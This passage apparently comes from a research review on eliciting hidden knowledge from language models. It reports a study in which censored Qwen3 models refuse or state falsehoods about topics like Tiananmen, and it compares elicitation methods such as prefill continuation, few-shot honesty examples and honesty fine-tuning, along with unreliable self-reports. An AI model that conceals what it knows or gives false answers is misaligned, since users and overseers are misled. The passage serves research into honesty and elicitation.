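Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, which gives researchers a more natural test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused or stated falsehoods but occasionally answered accurately, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

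Some of what worked on the constructed models also worked here. Having the model continue a text was again effective, as were showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions and fine-tuning it on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Over ten replies to each question, the smaller Qwen model produced 26 per cent of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73 per cent after. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model those facts, so it must have stored them already. The first two methods, which need no access to the weights, also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, more accurate.

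But having the Qwen models write the user's side of the conversation made them less honest than simply asking them did, even though this had been the most successful method on all three kinds of secret-keeping model.

No method removed all the falsehoods, and it is unclear whether the ones that helped did so by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat also helped, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples. Casademunt and colleagues think these methods may simply disrupt the model's training in concealment.

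When the researchers presented the Qwen models' own replies as another model's work, both models judged the accuracy of those replies nearly as well as an uncensored model did. When asked instead to admit any errors in its last reply, the smaller model reported errors more often after truthful replies than after false ones. Asking the model about its own conduct therefore failed to elicit its ability to tell true replies from false ones.

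This test has its own bias toward knowledge that the models already revealed occasionally, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions the models sometimes answered truthfully over those the models always refused.

### Withholding an answer and having no access to it

Most of these models can state what they know in the right circumstances. The quirky models give Alice the correct answer, and the censored models occasionally answer the question. In the terms used here, their knowledge is explicit and they withhold it. A method that weakens the concealment would not improve Haiku's account of carrying the 1, since there is no sign that Haiku is withholding a better explanation.

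In the split personality experiments, the adapter was very poor at catching invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can make up a figure without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to elicit.

A proper test would need a model that has stored a known fact, cannot report it, and has not been trained to hide it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that saw only one biography per person meet these conditions. Their results also suggest that methods that read hidden states would work poorly, because probes could rarely find a person's employer in advance. A method would first have to find the text that brings the fact out.
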